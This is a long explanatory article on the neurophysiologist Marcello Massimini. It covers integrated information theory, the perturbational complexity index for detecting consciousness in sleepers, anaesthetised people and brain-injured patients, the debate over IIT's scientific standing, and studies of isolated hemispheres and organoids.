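# Marcello Massimini on measuring consciousness in patients, other beings and AI

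## Who Massimini is and the theory he works from

Marcello Massimini, born in Milan in 1970, is an Italian physician and neurophysiologist who studies the electrical workings of the nervous system. He is a professor at the University of Milan and helped devise the perturbational complexity index (PCI), which measures how widespread and how varied the cortex's response to a magnetic pulse is. He and his colleagues use it to judge whether a person is conscious without asking that person to do anything. Consciousness here means having any experience at all, even a dream or a dull pain with no thought attached to it, so that there is something it is like to be that person or animal. Philosophers also call this phenomenal consciousness.

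Massimini took his medical degree in Milan in 1996 and a doctorate in physiology in 2001. Massimini (2018), in *Curriculum Vitae*, lists a period around 2000 in the physiologist Mircea Steriade's laboratory at Laval University in Quebec, followed by several years with Giulio Tononi at the University of Wisconsin. Tononi is the psychiatrist and neuroscientist whose theory of consciousness has guided Massimini's work since. Massimini first studied the sleeping brain, and *Marcello Massimini*, a profile from the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), credits him with the first high-density EEG recordings of sleeping people. EEG (electroencephalography) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. From 2009 to 2012 he was also a visiting professor with the ComaScience Group in Liège, Belgium. In 2013 he won a Scholar Award from an American charity, and the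 James S. McDonnell Foundation's *Consciousness and brain complexity* grant gave him $600,000 over six years. Massimini (2022), a later CV, dates both his full professorship in Milan and his CIFAR fellowship to 2016. Since 2018 he has also been scientific coordinator of the department for severe brain injury at the Don Gnocchi Foundation in Milan.

He has a financial interest in the field. In *Thermodynamics of consciousness*, a study of brain dynamics that he co-wrote, he declares that he co-founded Intrinsic Powers, a spin-off of his university, and owns shares in it. A patent application on assessing consciousness also names him. According to the declaration, neither the company nor the patent application affected the article. He disclosed the same stake in *Clinical utility and prospective of TMS–EEG*, a review by an international group of specialists. None of this counts against any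 particular result, but he may gain if hospitals adopt methods like his, and he is an author of the main papers on the index.

### Judging consciousness by behaviour

People usually judge whether someone else is conscious by their behaviour, such as purposeful movement or, better still, sensible answers to questions. In his grant summary for the James S. McDonnell Foundation, Massimini objects that this method fails every night when people dream. A dreamer lies still, takes in almost nothing from the room and answers nobody, yet has experiences, often vivid ones. Consciousness therefore does not require any exchange with the outside world at the time, and a lack of behaviour is poor evidence that someone is unconscious.

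With dreamers the mistake does no harm, because they wake up and say what they dreamt. Some patients never become able to report their experiences. After a severe brain injury, a person may fall into a coma, in which their eyes stay closed and nobody can wake them. Coma usually lasts a few weeks, after which the patient either dies or opens their eyes. Neurologists diagnose unresponsive wakefulness syndrome, formerly called the vegetative state, if the patient has periods of wakefulness but makes only reflex movements and shows no behavioural sign of awareness. A patient who shows small, unstable but clear signs of awareness is in a minimally conscious state, and emerges from it on regaining a working form of communication, in words or otherwise. A few patients wake with locked-in syndrome, fully conscious but almost completely paralysed and able to signal only with vertical eye movements.

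In his Italian essay *Complessità e coscienza* ("Complexity and consciousness"), Massimini puts the rate of wrong diagnoses at up to 43%, citing a 2005 review. He also retells the case that made the problem famous. The neuroscientist Adrian Owen and his colleagues put a young woman diagnosed as being in a vegetative state into a brain scanner and asked her to imagine playing tennis, then walking through her home. Her brain activity changed with each instruction in the same way as that of healthy volunteers. She had understood the instructions and was following them, although months of careful examination had found no sign of awareness.

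The scanner test can reveal hidden consciousness, but failing it does not prove that a patient is unconscious. To pass, a patient has to understand speech, want to cooperate and hold an image in mind for some time, and a brain injury can take away any of these abilities without ending experience. According to Massimini, about 90% of patients in a minimally conscious state fail, even though their bedside behaviour has already shown that they are conscious. He wanted to measure the capacity for consciousness directly from the brain, without requiring the patient to understand or cooperate.

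It was not obvious which feature of brain activity would show whether someone is conscious. The total amount of activity does not, since neurons in the cortex (the folded outer layer of the brain) keep firing in deep dreamless sleep, at times more than in quiet wakefulness. Synchrony, the coordinated firing of distant groups of neurons at around 40 cycles a second, is also unreliable. Researchers had placed hopes in it because it accompanies the conscious perception of things like faces, but fast synchronous rhythms can persist under anaesthesia, in coma and during generalised epileptic seizures, when consciousness is gone and the brain is, if anything, overactive. Massimini concluded that he needed a theory to work out what to look for.

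### Integrated information theory

Massimini took up Tononi's integrated information theory (IIT), which dates from 2004 and is now in its fourth version. According to that version, consciousness is the cause-effect structure that a physical system specifies as a whole. This structure is roughly the full pattern of how the system's parts affect one another, to the extent that the pattern cannot be broken down into separate pieces. In his essay, Massimini uses an older, simpler wording, that a system is conscious to the extent that it can integrate information.

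IIT starts from experience and works back to the brain. Each experience is differentiated, meaning that it differs from a vast number of others the same person could have had. It is also integrated, since a person has one experience at a time and does not see the left half of a scene separately from the right. Tononi infers that whatever physical thing supports experience must have both properties too, so it must have very many possible states and act as one whole. The theory depends heavily on this inference, and someone who sees no reason why the physical basis of experience should share the features of experience can reject the theory at this step.

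Massimini explains differentiation by comparing a person with a photodiode, a simple electronic part that detects light. Both can indicate whether a screen in front of them is light or dark. When the photodiode registers light, it rules out only one alternative. Information theory assigns log₂ N bits to a choice among N equally likely alternatives, so the photodiode yields log₂ 2 = 1 bit. A person who sees the lit screen rules out darkness and also every frame of every film that might have appeared there instead, each of which would have been a different experience.

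But a large repertoire of states is not enough for consciousness. An idealised digital camera has a sensor with a million photodiodes, which can take 2^1,000,000 different states, yet few people think that a camera sees anything. On this account, the camera lacks integration. No photodiode affects any other, so someone could saw the sensor in half and each half would work as before. Massimini contrasts this with patients whose surgeons cut the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres joining the two halves of the brain. He takes Roger Sperry's studies of these patients to show that the cut leaves two separate consciousnesses in one skull.

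Integration without differentiation is not enough either. If every element connects to every other in the same way, the whole network switches on and off together, so it has hardly more states than the photodiode. In computer simulations of very small systems, the theory's own measure, phi (Φ), is high only when the elements have different patterns of connection and can still all reach one another.

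The cerebellum is the best real example. It sits at the back of the skull and, by Massimini's figures, has 80 billion neurons against 30 billion in the cortex. It has rich internal wiring and the same range of chemical messengers as the cortex, takes in signals from the eyes and ears, and sends out commands that shape movement. Yet when surgeons remove all of it, patients move clumsily but their stream of experience goes on as before, whereas widespread damage to the cortex or to the thalamus beneath it abolishes consciousness. Tononi and Koch (2014), in *Consciousness*, use the same contrast to argue that listing the brain activity that accompanies experience is not enough, because such a list cannot explain why the cortex matters and the cerebellum does not. IIT's explanation is that the cerebellum consists of a great many small modules that barely interact, which makes it more like the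 camera, while the cortex has specialised areas with long-range connections between them. This counts in the theory's favour, but only modestly, because neurologists knew the facts about the cerebellum long before Tononi proposed the theory.

For sleep and anaesthesia, IIT gives something closer to a prediction. When consciousness fades, the cortex and thalamus should break up into modules that no longer affect one another, be limited to a few stereotyped states, or both. Computing Φ to check this is infeasible because it would require putting the system into every possible state and considering every way of dividing it in two. A system with just 20 on-off elements has about a million states and half a million such divisions.

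Massimini's answer was an approximation. He argues that to find out whether parts of the brain affect one another, one has to stimulate one part and see what happens elsewhere. Observing spontaneous activity isn't enough, because parts can be coordinated without interacting, just as all the clocks in the world may agree without forming a single system. He uses TMS-EEG, which combines transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS) with recordings from electrodes on the scalp (EEG). A coil held against the head produces a strong magnetic pulse lasting less than a thousandth of a second. The pulse passes through the skull and induces a current in the cortex below, making the neurons there fire together. The signal then travels along whatever connections are available, and the electrodes record the response from a few milliseconds onwards. A navigation system that uses the person's own brain scan lets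 the experimenter hit the same spot again. In a brain of isolated modules, the response should stay local and die out quickly. In a brain that has lost differentiation, it should spread everywhere but look the same everywhere. Only a brain with both integration and differentiation should give a response that is widespread and also varies from place to place, and PCI measures how far the response has both features.

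### *Sizing up Consciousness*

Massimini and Tononi set out this line of thought for general readers in a short book, published in Italian in 2013 as *Nulla di più grande* ("Nothing greater"). Oxford University Press published the English version, *Sizing up Consciousness*, in 2018.

It opens with a medical student holding a human brain. Massimini describes the same scene in his essay and says it happened to him. During the student's first autopsy, the pathologist lifts out the brain and lays it on the open palms of the nearest student, who has just examined the liver and the heart. The brain is wet and soft, weighs about a kilo and a half, and until a few hours earlier held everything a person knew and remembered. The student asks what is special about this object. The answer cannot be its electrical signals or its number of neurons, because the heart also produces electrical signals and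 the cerebellum has more neurons than the rest of the brain. Massimini compares the moment to that of the Apollo astronauts who found they could hide the Earth behind a thumb.

The student's question leads Massimini and Tononi to ask why consciousness fades in deep sleep while neurons stay active, and whether a patient can be conscious with only an island of working cortex amid widespread damage. They also ask whether an octopus could be conscious, or a machine that outperforms people at recognising faces. From IIT they derive practical rules for measuring consciousness. The measurer must perturb the brain as well as observe it, check how varied the response is as well as how far it spreads, record over fractions of a second, and bypass the senses and the muscles. They concede that the result falls far short of Φ. In later chapters of the book they discuss animals and machines, and deny in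 passing that a software simulation of a brain would be conscious.

The review journal CHOICE rated the book "Essential. All Readers." On Goodreads, about four in five of its roughly 90 ratings are four or five stars, though several reviewers object sharply. One reader found the camera example too easy and asked what would follow if the photodiodes fed an integrated circuit that could recognise faces. An Italian reader noticed that if consciousness comes in degrees, even a lone photodiode may have a little of it. A third accepted PCI as a useful physiological marker but denied that it has anything to do with why experience exists.

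The last complaint seems right, though limited. In his essay, Massimini discusses philosophical zombies, imaginary creatures physically identical to people but without any experience, which some philosophers use to argue that no physical account can explain consciousness. He grants that such arguments are logically tenable but sets them aside because they risk dulling curiosity. That is a reasonable choice for a clinician, but it means his measurements leave the philosophers' question unresolved.

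### The dispute over whether IIT is science

IIT has attracted both serious interest and hostility. The neuroscientist Anil Seth, who has criticised the theory, reported in Nautilus that nearly half of those surveyed at the field's main conference thought it definitely or probably promising. Then in September 2023 researchers posted an open letter, signed by 124 people, calling it pseudoscience.

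An experiment prompted the letter, according to The New York Times (2025). A team called the Cogitate Consortium had set out to test IIT against a rival, global neuronal workspace theory, which holds that people become conscious of something when regions at the front of the brain broadcast it across the whole brain. Supporters of both theories endorsed the design. The team recorded the brain activity of 267 volunteers while they noticed, or failed to notice, images on a screen. Both theories got some predictions right and others wrong. The neuroscientist Hakwan Lau, who has a theory of his own and reviewed the study for the journal *Nature*, judged that it did not really test either theory, and later helped write the letter. The signatories argued that the experiment left the core of IIT untouched, and that the theory implies that even plants might be slightly conscious. They believed they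 had a duty to protect the public from misinformation.

Many who were not followers of IIT thought the letter went too far in calling it pseudoscience. The philosopher David Chalmers agreed that IIT has many problems, but in a post reproduced by ScienceAlert he compared the charge to "dropping a nuclear bomb over a regional dispute". Erik Hoel, a former student of Tononi's, said in Scientific American's *Prominent Consciousness Theory Is Slammed as Bogus Science* that other theories of consciousness are just as hard to test and that the letter singled IIT out.

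The argument moved to *Nature Neuroscience* in the spring of 2025, where the critics set out their case at length. In *Consciousness or pseudo-consciousness?*, Tononi, Albantakis and colleagues (2025) answered them. Massimini is one of the reply's 22 authors, so he has publicly sided with the theory, although no particular sentence can be attributed to him. Tononi and colleagues dismiss the letter as having "much fervor and little fact". They maintain that IIT accounts for consciousness in objective, testable terms, and that the attack exposes a crisis in the dominant view, computational functionalism, which holds that carrying out the right computations is enough for consciousness. In a separate comment, *A science of consciousness beyond pseudo-science and pseudo-consciousness*, Gomez-Marin and Seth (2025) critically examined the charge and looked for lessons for the field.

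The label "pseudoscience" doesn't fit well with IIT, because its supporters agreed in advance to a test and then saw some of their predictions fail. The critics have a stronger case when they make the narrower complaint that the predictions researchers can check are not IIT's boldest claims, and that other theories might make the same predictions, as the psychologist Joel Snyder told The New York Times about the Cogitate results.

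The same complaint applies to PCI, though it is less serious there. A theory on which consciousness has nothing to do with Φ could also predict that a conscious brain responds to a pulse in a widespread and varied way, so good results with the index would support IIT only weakly. For the same reason, the index could still be valid if IIT were false. TMS-EEG was not among the Cogitate team's three recording methods, and Massimini proposes to calibrate his measure on conditions in which consciousness is known to be present or absent, which does not require accepting any of IIT.

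## Experiments on sleepers, anaesthetised people and patients

The first test, from Tononi's laboratory in Wisconsin, was *Breakdown of cortical effective connectivity during sleep* (2005). Massimini, Tononi and four colleagues asked why consciousness fades early in the night although the cortex stays active. Six volunteers lay on a reclining chair with their eyes closed and fell asleep. Roughly every two seconds, a coil sent a pulse into the right premotor cortex, an area near the front of the brain with many long-range connections, while 60 electrodes recorded the response. The pulses had 90% of the strength needed to make a muscle twitch, and the volunteers said they did not notice them.

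When the volunteers were awake, the area under the coil responded after about 15 milliseconds. Waves of activity then moved to connected areas several centimetres away, including some on the other side of the brain, and continued for about 300 milliseconds. In deep sleep the first wave was twice as large, but the activity stayed where it started and ended by 150 milliseconds. All six volunteers showed this difference. In the drowsy stage between waking and sleep, the activity spread only as far as the matching area in the other hemisphere.

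The spontaneous EEG alone would have suggested the opposite, because the rhythms of distant areas stay coordinated during deep sleep, and by some measures become more coordinated. The thalamus can hold back signals from the senses during sleep, but that can't explain why the activity failed to spread, because the pulse stimulates the cortex directly.

The team was not certain what stops the activity. Their leading suggestion was that cortical neurons in deep sleep repeatedly fall silent for short periods. Any burst of activity, natural or artificial, would soon silence the local neurons and interrupt the chain of cause and effect.

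How far the response travels does not work as a measure of consciousness, though the 2005 result suggested it as an easy one. Massimini and his colleagues later found that a stronger pulse to a sleeping brain can set off a large slow wave that sweeps over much of the cortex, with many areas doing the same thing for a few hundred milliseconds, while the sleeper remains unconscious. They needed a number that would also reflect how much activity differs between areas.

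### How PCI works

Casali and colleagues (2013) introduced that number in *A Theoretically Based Index of Consciousness Independent of Sensory Processing and Behavior*. Massimini is the senior author, and the paper credits him and Adenauer Casali, then a researcher in Milan, with conceiving the index. The calculation has five steps.

1. The experimenter gives some 150 to 250 pulses at one spot and averages the EEG responses.
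2. Each electrode picks up a blurred mixture of signals, so a computer model of the head works back from the scalp to estimate which parts of the cortex produced the currents.
3. A statistical test compares these currents with what chance fluctuation would produce. The result is a table with a row for each location in the cortex and a column for each instant in the first 300 milliseconds. An entry is 1 if the pulse caused significant activity there at that moment, and 0 if it did not.
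4. A compression algorithm published by Abraham Lempel and Jacob Ziv in 1976 counts how many different patterns it takes to describe the table.
5. A final division corrects the count for the size of the table and for the share of ones in it.

The fourth step is easiest to follow on a short string of digits. The algorithm reads from left to right and keeps going as long as the digits since the last cut repeat something that began earlier in the string. As soon as they form something new, it cuts, and the piece it has cut off counts as one phrase. Anything left over at the end counts as a phrase too. Here are three strings of 16 digits:

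| String | Phrases | Count |
|---|---|---|
| 0000000000000000 | 0 · 000000000000000 | 2 |
| 0101010101010101 | 0 · 1 · 01010101010101 | 3 |
| 0001101001000101 | 0 · 001 · 10 · 100 · 1000 · 101 | 6 |

After the first zero of the top string, nothing new ever comes, so the rest makes a single phrase. The alternating string needs one more phrase because the digit 1 is new when it first appears. The bottom string keeps producing combinations that have not occurred before. These counts only illustrate the compression step. They are not PCI values, which come from a far larger table and from the correction in the fifth step:

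PCI = c × log₂ L ÷ (L × H)

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Here c is the number of phrases, L is the number of entries in the table, p is the share of entries that are 1, and H is the entropy. H is largest (1) when half the entries are ones and falls to about 0.47 when a tenth are. A long random sequence with the same share of ones needs about L × H ÷ log₂ L phrases. PCI divides c by this number, so it approaches 1 when the response is as patternless as a random sequence. Without this correction, a strong response could score higher than a weak one just by filling in more of the table. If H is close to zero, meaning that the pulse caused hardly any significant activity, researchers set PCI to 0.

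A purely local response scores low because its ones are concentrated in a few rows. A few phrases cover the blank rows, and the total stays well below what the same number of scattered ones would need. A uniform response fills many rows but also scores low, because the rows are nearly identical and add few new phrases. In one volunteer, PCI was 0.51 during wakefulness. In deep sleep, it was 0.21 after a pulse of the same strength, which produced only a local response, and 0.23 after a much stronger pulse, which set off a slow wave across the cortex.

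Random digits need the most phrases, so noise unrelated to the pulse would make the brain's response look highly complex if it were left in. Averaging over many pulses removes most of this noise, and the statistical test sets most of the remainder to zero, leaving the activity that the pulse caused. This is an advantage over measures that compress the spontaneous EEG, where muscle activity or a set of independent local rhythms can raise the score.

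The result also does not seem to depend on this particular algorithm. In his doctoral thesis, *Probing the Brain's Capacity for Consciousness*, which Massimini co-supervised, Casali (2011) also tried a version based on a different measure of complexity, and it too separated conscious from unconscious volunteers.

### The 2013 results

Casali and colleagues calculated PCI for 32 healthy people and 20 patients with brain injuries, partly from recordings that the group had published before.

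| Condition | People | PCI |
|---|---|---|
| Awake and healthy | 32 | 0.44–0.67 |
| Deep (non-REM) sleep | 6 | 0.18–0.28 |
| Midazolam, deep sedation | 6 | 0.23–0.31 |
| Propofol anaesthesia | 6 | 0.13–0.30 |
| Xenon anaesthesia | 6 | 0.12–0.31 |
| Propofol, lighter sedation | 6 | 0.34–0.42 |
| REM sleep, with a dream reported on waking | 1 | 0.46 |
| Unresponsive wakefulness syndrome | 6 | 0.19–0.31 |
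| Minimally conscious state | 6 | 0.32–0.49 |
| Emerged from minimally conscious state | 6 | 0.37–0.52 |
| Locked-in syndrome | 2 | 0.51–0.62 |

Among healthy people, the highest score under sleep or full anaesthesia was 0.31, below the lowest score in wakefulness, 0.44. The three drugs act on the brain in different ways, so it is less likely that PCI was measuring a side effect of one of them. Scores in healthy volunteers also did not vary significantly with which of five brain areas the experimenters stimulated, or how strongly, provided the pulse produced a response.

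The evidence from patients was less secure, because the highest score in an unresponsive patient was 0.31 and the lowest in a minimally conscious one was 0.32. Casali and colleagues had chosen patients whose diagnosis stayed the same over a week of repeated examinations. This was sensible for a first test, but it left out the doubtful cases for which doctors would most want help. They described the study as hypothesis-generating and asked for larger samples.

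Another weakness of the study was that it relied on behaviour, the criterion that PCI was supposed to replace. The team judged that volunteers under anaesthesia had lost consciousness because they did not respond to prodding. Only one healthy person in the study, the dreamer, was conscious while cut off from the room. Casali and colleagues therefore named dreaming and ketamine as the next states to test. A high dose of ketamine leaves people unresponsive, but many of them describe vivid experiences afterwards. A low PCI in these states would have meant that it measured responsiveness rather than consciousness.

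### Setting a cut-off

Casarotto, Comanducci and colleagues (2016), with Massimini again as senior author, ran these tests in *Stratification of unresponsive patients by an independently validated index of brain complexity*. They began with a benchmark group of 150 people, both healthy volunteers and brain-injured patients who could communicate. All of them could say, at the time or afterwards, whether they had been experiencing anything. The conscious conditions included wakefulness, dreaming and ketamine anaesthesia, and the unconscious ones were deep sleep and anaesthesia with midazolam, propofol or xenon.

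The team set the cut-off using receiver operating characteristic analysis, a standard procedure that records how many conscious and unconscious cases each possible threshold classifies correctly. A threshold of 0.31 classified every case correctly, giving a sensitivity and a specificity of 100%. These figures are slightly optimistic because the team chose the threshold on the same data. But a measure of responsiveness could not have classified every case correctly at any threshold, because dreamers and people on ketamine were conscious but unresponsive, and they still scored high on the team's measure.

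The team then applied the fixed cut-off to patients who could not communicate. Each patient's score was the highest value from any of the places stimulated, because a pulse aimed at damaged cortex may produce no response. Of 38 patients in a minimally conscious state, 36 scored above the cut-off, a sensitivity of 94.7%. With so few patients, the true rate could plausibly be between about 82% and 99%. Even 82% is far higher than the sensitivity of the scanner test in which patients are told to imagine playing tennis, which most minimally conscious patients fail.

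The 43 patients with unresponsive wakefulness syndrome fell into three groups. In 13 the pulse produced no significant response, and 21 had the simple, stereotyped response typical of deep sleep and anaesthesia. The other nine scored as high as conscious people in the benchmark group, although repeated examinations had found only reflexes. These nine were more likely than the others to recover consciousness later. Casarotto and colleagues concluded that such patients "may retain a capacity for consciousness" that their behaviour does not express.

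In *Sleep-like cortical OFF-periods disrupt causality and complexity in the brain*, Rosanova, Fecchio and colleagues (2018) traced the loss of complexity in low-scoring unresponsive patients to silent periods in the cortex like those of deep sleep. If that is right, some of these patients have an intact cortex that keeps falling silent, and a treatment that prevented the silences might help them.

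Sinitsyn, Poydasheva and colleagues (2020) repeated the patient study in Moscow, reporting the results in *Detecting the Potential for Consciousness in Unresponsive Patients*. They tested 24 patients with the same equipment and cut-off, and the people who analysed the recordings did not know the diagnoses. Eleven of 12 minimally conscious patients scored above 0.31, as did 4 of 11 unresponsive ones. The replication was not fully independent, because two co-authors belong to the Milan group and one of them helped analyse the recordings. The team could follow up only three of the four high-scoring unresponsive patients. After six months, one had progressed to a minimally conscious state and two had not improved.

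### When the ordinary EEG looks bad

Hospitals already record spontaneous EEG from these patients, which is cheap and needs no magnetic coil. A normal or nearly normal EEG is good evidence of consciousness, but many conscious patients don't have one. Casarotto, Hassan and colleagues (2023), in *Dissociations between spontaneous EEG features and the Perturbational Complexity Index*, compared spontaneous EEG with PCI in 39 minimally conscious patients. Many had mostly slow delta waves, which dominate deep sleep, and very little of the faster alpha rhythm that healthy people show when they rest awake. A doctor might have taken these patients for unconscious from the EEG alone, but PCI was above the cut-off in every one of them.

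The perfect score should not count as a new estimate of sensitivity, because 28 of the 40 patients the team recruited had already appeared in the 2016 study. The comparison does show that the two methods can disagree, and that when they disagreed about patients with visible signs of awareness, PCI was the one that matched the bedside examination. The Moscow results are consistent with this, since two minimally conscious patients there had high PCI despite severely abnormal EEGs.

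*Spatiotemporal brain complexity quantifies consciousness outside of perturbation paradigms*, a 2025 paper, argues that consciousness can be measured without delivering a pulse to the brain, using the complexity of the brain's own activity. If this held up in patients like these, testing would be much easier for hospitals.

### Clinical use in 2025 and 2026

PCI is still mainly a research tool. Guidelines on diagnosing these patients say only that it may be able to distinguish a minimally conscious state from unresponsive wakefulness syndrome. In Moscow the whole procedure took up to three hours per patient, and in half the patients the team could stimulate only one place, because they tired too quickly or their injuries were too extensive. *Clinical utility and prospective of TMS–EEG* (2026) warns that the pulse can make scalp and face muscles twitch, which leaves traces in the recording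 that are particularly hard to remove.

The analysis is laborious too, because it requires a model of the head and an estimate of the currents in the cortex. A faster variant works directly on the signals from the electrodes. In *Evaluating Alzheimer's disease with the TMS-EEG perturbation complexity index*, Hagan, Buss and colleagues (2026) applied this variant to people with early Alzheimer's disease. Results from one version do not necessarily hold for the other, and the cut-off of 0.31 applies to the original.

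Researchers are now studying the method in intensive care, where families and doctors may be deciding whether to continue life support. *Covert brain complexity in the intensive care unit*, published in 2026, is one such study. A larger trial began in Boston in November 2024 and runs until August 2029. It will enrol 120 patients, according to BiotechHunter's *Measuring Brain Complexity to Detect and Predict Recovery of Consciousness*, a copy of the trial's registry entry. The investigators will examine each patient repeatedly at the bedside, look for responses to instructions in the EEG and in a brain scanner, and classify the patient by the best result from any of the three tests. They will compare PCI-type measurements with that classification and, as DecenTrialz's listing of the trial adds, with the patient's recovery six months after the injury. The listing names two investigators, one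 of whom, Melanie Boly, co-authored the 2013 and 2016 papers.

The trial should give a much better idea of how well the method predicts recovery. It is less suited to testing whether PCI detects consciousness that everything else misses. If a conscious patient fails all three other tests, the trial will count them as unconscious, and a high PCI score will look like a false positive.

### Can anyone check a high score?

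The same difficulty applies to the nine patients who scored high in the 2016 study. They could not report anything, so nobody knows how many were conscious. Casarotto and colleagues therefore gave a sensitivity for minimally conscious patients but no specificity for unresponsive ones.

They extrapolate from patients whose awareness could be confirmed. The cut-off worked in everyone who could report, including people with brain injuries, and in nearly all patients who showed small signs of awareness, so it should also work in patients who differ from these only in showing no signs. The argument is reasonable, but it assumes that unresponsive patients do differ only in that way. A severe injury might leave enough cortex to produce a complex response while destroying something else that consciousness needs. The test would then wrongly count the patient as conscious, and results from healthy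 volunteers and talking patients would not reveal the mistake.

Later recovery is only limited evidence that a patient with a high PCI was conscious when tested. A patient who scores high in March and follows instructions in June may have been conscious in March, or may have had a brain that was on its way to recovering consciousness. A better check would be to measure PCI in unresponsive patients who can follow instructions in a scanner, like the woman who imagined playing tennis. Casali and colleagues called for this in 2013. It could show that PCI detects some hidden consciousness, but not what a high score means in patients who also fail the scanner test.

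Doctors should also be careful with low PCI scores, which do not prove that a patient is unconscious. Two minimally conscious patients in the 2016 study scored below the cut-off, and a score of 0 may mean only that no pulse reached working cortex.

### Consciousness or cortical performance?

A more basic objection is that PCI may track how well the cortex is working. A healthy cortex normally comes with consciousness, so a measure of cortical performance would classify almost every case correctly without measuring consciousness.

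If "performance" means perceiving, thinking and acting, the Milan group's results are good evidence that PCI doesn't simply measure performance. Dreamers and people on ketamine score high even though they do nothing useful with their surroundings. Minimally conscious patients also score high, though their abilities are very poor and their EEG often looks poor too. In Moscow, patients who could follow simple commands did not score significantly higher than minimally conscious patients who could not. Among the unresponsive patients there, those with high PCI and those with low PCI had similar scores on the bedside scale.

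But "performance" can also mean the ability of cortical areas to exchange varied signals, whatever the person does with them. PCI is designed to measure this ability, and the Milan group thinks consciousness depends on it. The experiments so far can't separate the ability from consciousness, because in everyone who could report, a complex response and consciousness were either both present or both absent. Intermediate scores can't separate them either. Lightly sedated volunteers and minimally conscious patients tend to score lower than healthy people who are awake, which might mean that they are less conscious, or that they are fully conscious with a cortex that works less well.

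To decide the matter, researchers would need a case where one occurs without the other, such as a drug that leaves the response to the pulse complex while people reliably report afterwards that they experienced nothing. Even then, a defender of PCI could answer that these people had experiences and forgot them.

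## Extending tests to cases where nobody can report

People can describe their experiences after they wake from a dream or after ketamine wears off. In *Are There Islands of Awareness?*, Bayne, Seth and Massimini (2020) considered brain tissue that could never report an experience. Tim Bayne is a philosopher at Monash University, and Anil Seth is the neuroscientist who has criticised IIT. The three declare that they contributed equally, so the argument belongs to all of them.

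They define an island of awareness as a stream of consciousness that receives nothing from the senses, including those inside the body, and cannot express itself through movement. The woman who imagined playing tennis in the scanner was not an example, because she could hear the instructions. Patients with severe Guillain-Barré syndrome, an inflammation of the nerves, come closer to this. The disease can paralyse them so completely that they appear brain-dead, yet some later remember being vividly conscious. But they keep some sensation, and their nerves can recover.

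Bayne, Seth and Massimini discuss three candidates for true islands. One is a brain kept alive outside the body. In 2019 Vrselja and colleagues connected pig brains, up to four hours after death, to a system that supplied oxygen and nutrients in a fluid. Circulation and many cell functions returned for several hours, but there was no EEG response. The fluid contained a drug that suppresses neural activity, so the experiment doesn't show what the brains could have done without it.

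The second candidate is a brain hemisphere isolated by surgery. In a hemispherotomy, surgeons treat a child's severe epilepsy by cutting the connections between the diseased hemisphere and the rest of the brain, leaving the hemisphere in the skull with its blood supply intact. The other hemisphere keeps the child conscious, but the child cannot report on the isolated one because its signals don't reach the hemisphere that produces speech.

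The third candidate is the neural organoid, a tiny three-dimensional structure that researchers grow from stem cells and that resembles the developing brain in some ways. Unlike the other two candidates, organoids have never had a body or received signals from the outside world, which some people may take as a reason to doubt that they could be conscious. But an organoid develops as a whole and has not been damaged by surgery or death.

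Whether an isolated hemisphere could be conscious depends partly on what the structures beneath the cortex do. If they only keep the cortex active, electrical or chemical stimulation might replace them. But if they are part of the physical basis of consciousness, a hemisphere without them could never be conscious, though a whole brain outside the body still might be. Some theorists hold that this physical basis extends into the body and its surroundings, which would make islands of awareness impossible. Finding one would therefore count against their view. IIT allows such islands and predicts that their degree of consciousness would depend on Φ.

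The three propose looking for islands by measuring how the tissue responds to a pulse, as PCI does, because this requires neither senses nor muscles. The pulse could be risky in a hemisphere prone to seizures, so they also suggest measuring the complexity of its spontaneous EEG. They would then compare the results with those from dreamers and minimally conscious patients. They accept that cut-offs from ordinary brains may be less reliable in unusual tissue, and that even a convincing score would not show what the experience was like.

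### Recordings from disconnected hemispheres

*Hemispherotomy leads to persistent sleep-like slow waves in the isolated cortex* (Colombo, Favaro and colleagues, 2025) examines the second candidate. Massimini is the last author, and Bayne and Seth are co-authors. The team used existing routine EEGs from ten children at a Milan hospital, recorded while the children were awake. Surgeons had disconnected a whole hemisphere in seven children and a large part of one in the other three. Each child had one recording from the year before surgery and one from six months to three years after it.

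The team measured the strength of slow waves, below two cycles a second, and a quantity called the spectral exponent. In most EEGs, power falls as frequency rises, roughly according to the formula

power ≈ constant × frequency^β

where β is the spectral exponent. If β is −2, doubling the frequency cuts the power to a quarter, and if β is −3, to an eighth. A more negative exponent therefore means that slow activity dominates more strongly, which is typical of deep sleep and anaesthesia.

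After surgery, slow waves became stronger and the exponent became more negative in the isolated cortex of all ten children. The other hemisphere showed no significant change. Colombo and colleagues then compared the exponents with those of 44 healthy children who had fallen asleep during an EEG. The exponents of the connected hemispheres matched those of wakefulness, while those of the isolated cortex fell between the second and third (deepest) stages of non-REM sleep. The slow waves in the isolated cortex were smaller and longer than in ordinary sleep, and there were no sleep spindles, the short bursts of faster rhythm that depend on the thalamus.

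Colombo and colleagues provisionally conclude that awareness in the isolated cortex is absent or reduced. That is a fair reading, but the evidence is indirect. In one large survey they cite, only about 70% of reports from the deepest sleep were of no experience at all. People with Angelman syndrome, a genetic condition, can be conscious despite strong slow waves, and so could many of the Milan group's own minimally conscious patients. A slow EEG is therefore weak evidence of unconsciousness.

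The study was also limited because the diseased cortex was already somewhat slow before surgery, and 19 scalp electrodes could miss a small region that was still active. The team applied no magnetic pulses during the recordings, so they could not calculate PCI. They list TMS-EEG among the next steps.

Brain scans of such patients look less like deep sleep. Blauwblomme, Demertzi and colleagues (2020), in *Complete hemispherotomy leads to lateralized functional organization and lower level of consciousness*, scanned two children and found organised networks in the isolated hemisphere. A computer classifier matched the pattern most closely to that of minimally conscious patients. Bauer, Gauvry and colleagues (2026), in *Default-mode network activity is retained in the isolated hemisphere*, scanned 26 patients in Bonn, eight of whom had an isolated hemisphere intact enough to analyse. In these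 eight, activity still rose and fell together across the default-mode network, a group of regions that becomes more active when people daydream or remember. But the usual opposition between this network's activity and that of other areas had weakened.

Bauer and colleagues regard activity in this network as necessary for consciousness but not sufficient. The network can persist in coma, general anaesthesia and deep sleep, so the scans do not contradict the EEG results. Its activity may not even be necessary, because psychedelic drugs can disrupt the network while people have vivid experiences. The Bonn team also recommends PCI as a more direct test.

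### Organoids

Massimini had already considered the third candidate with the philosopher Andrea Lavazza. In *Cerebral organoids* (2018), they asked when an organoid might begin to feel something, especially pain. Organoids at the time were a few millimetres across and had no blood vessels. Their cells resembled those of a fetal brain at 19 to 24 weeks in some respects, and older organoids had working connections between neurons. None showed the complex electrical activity of a conscious cortex.

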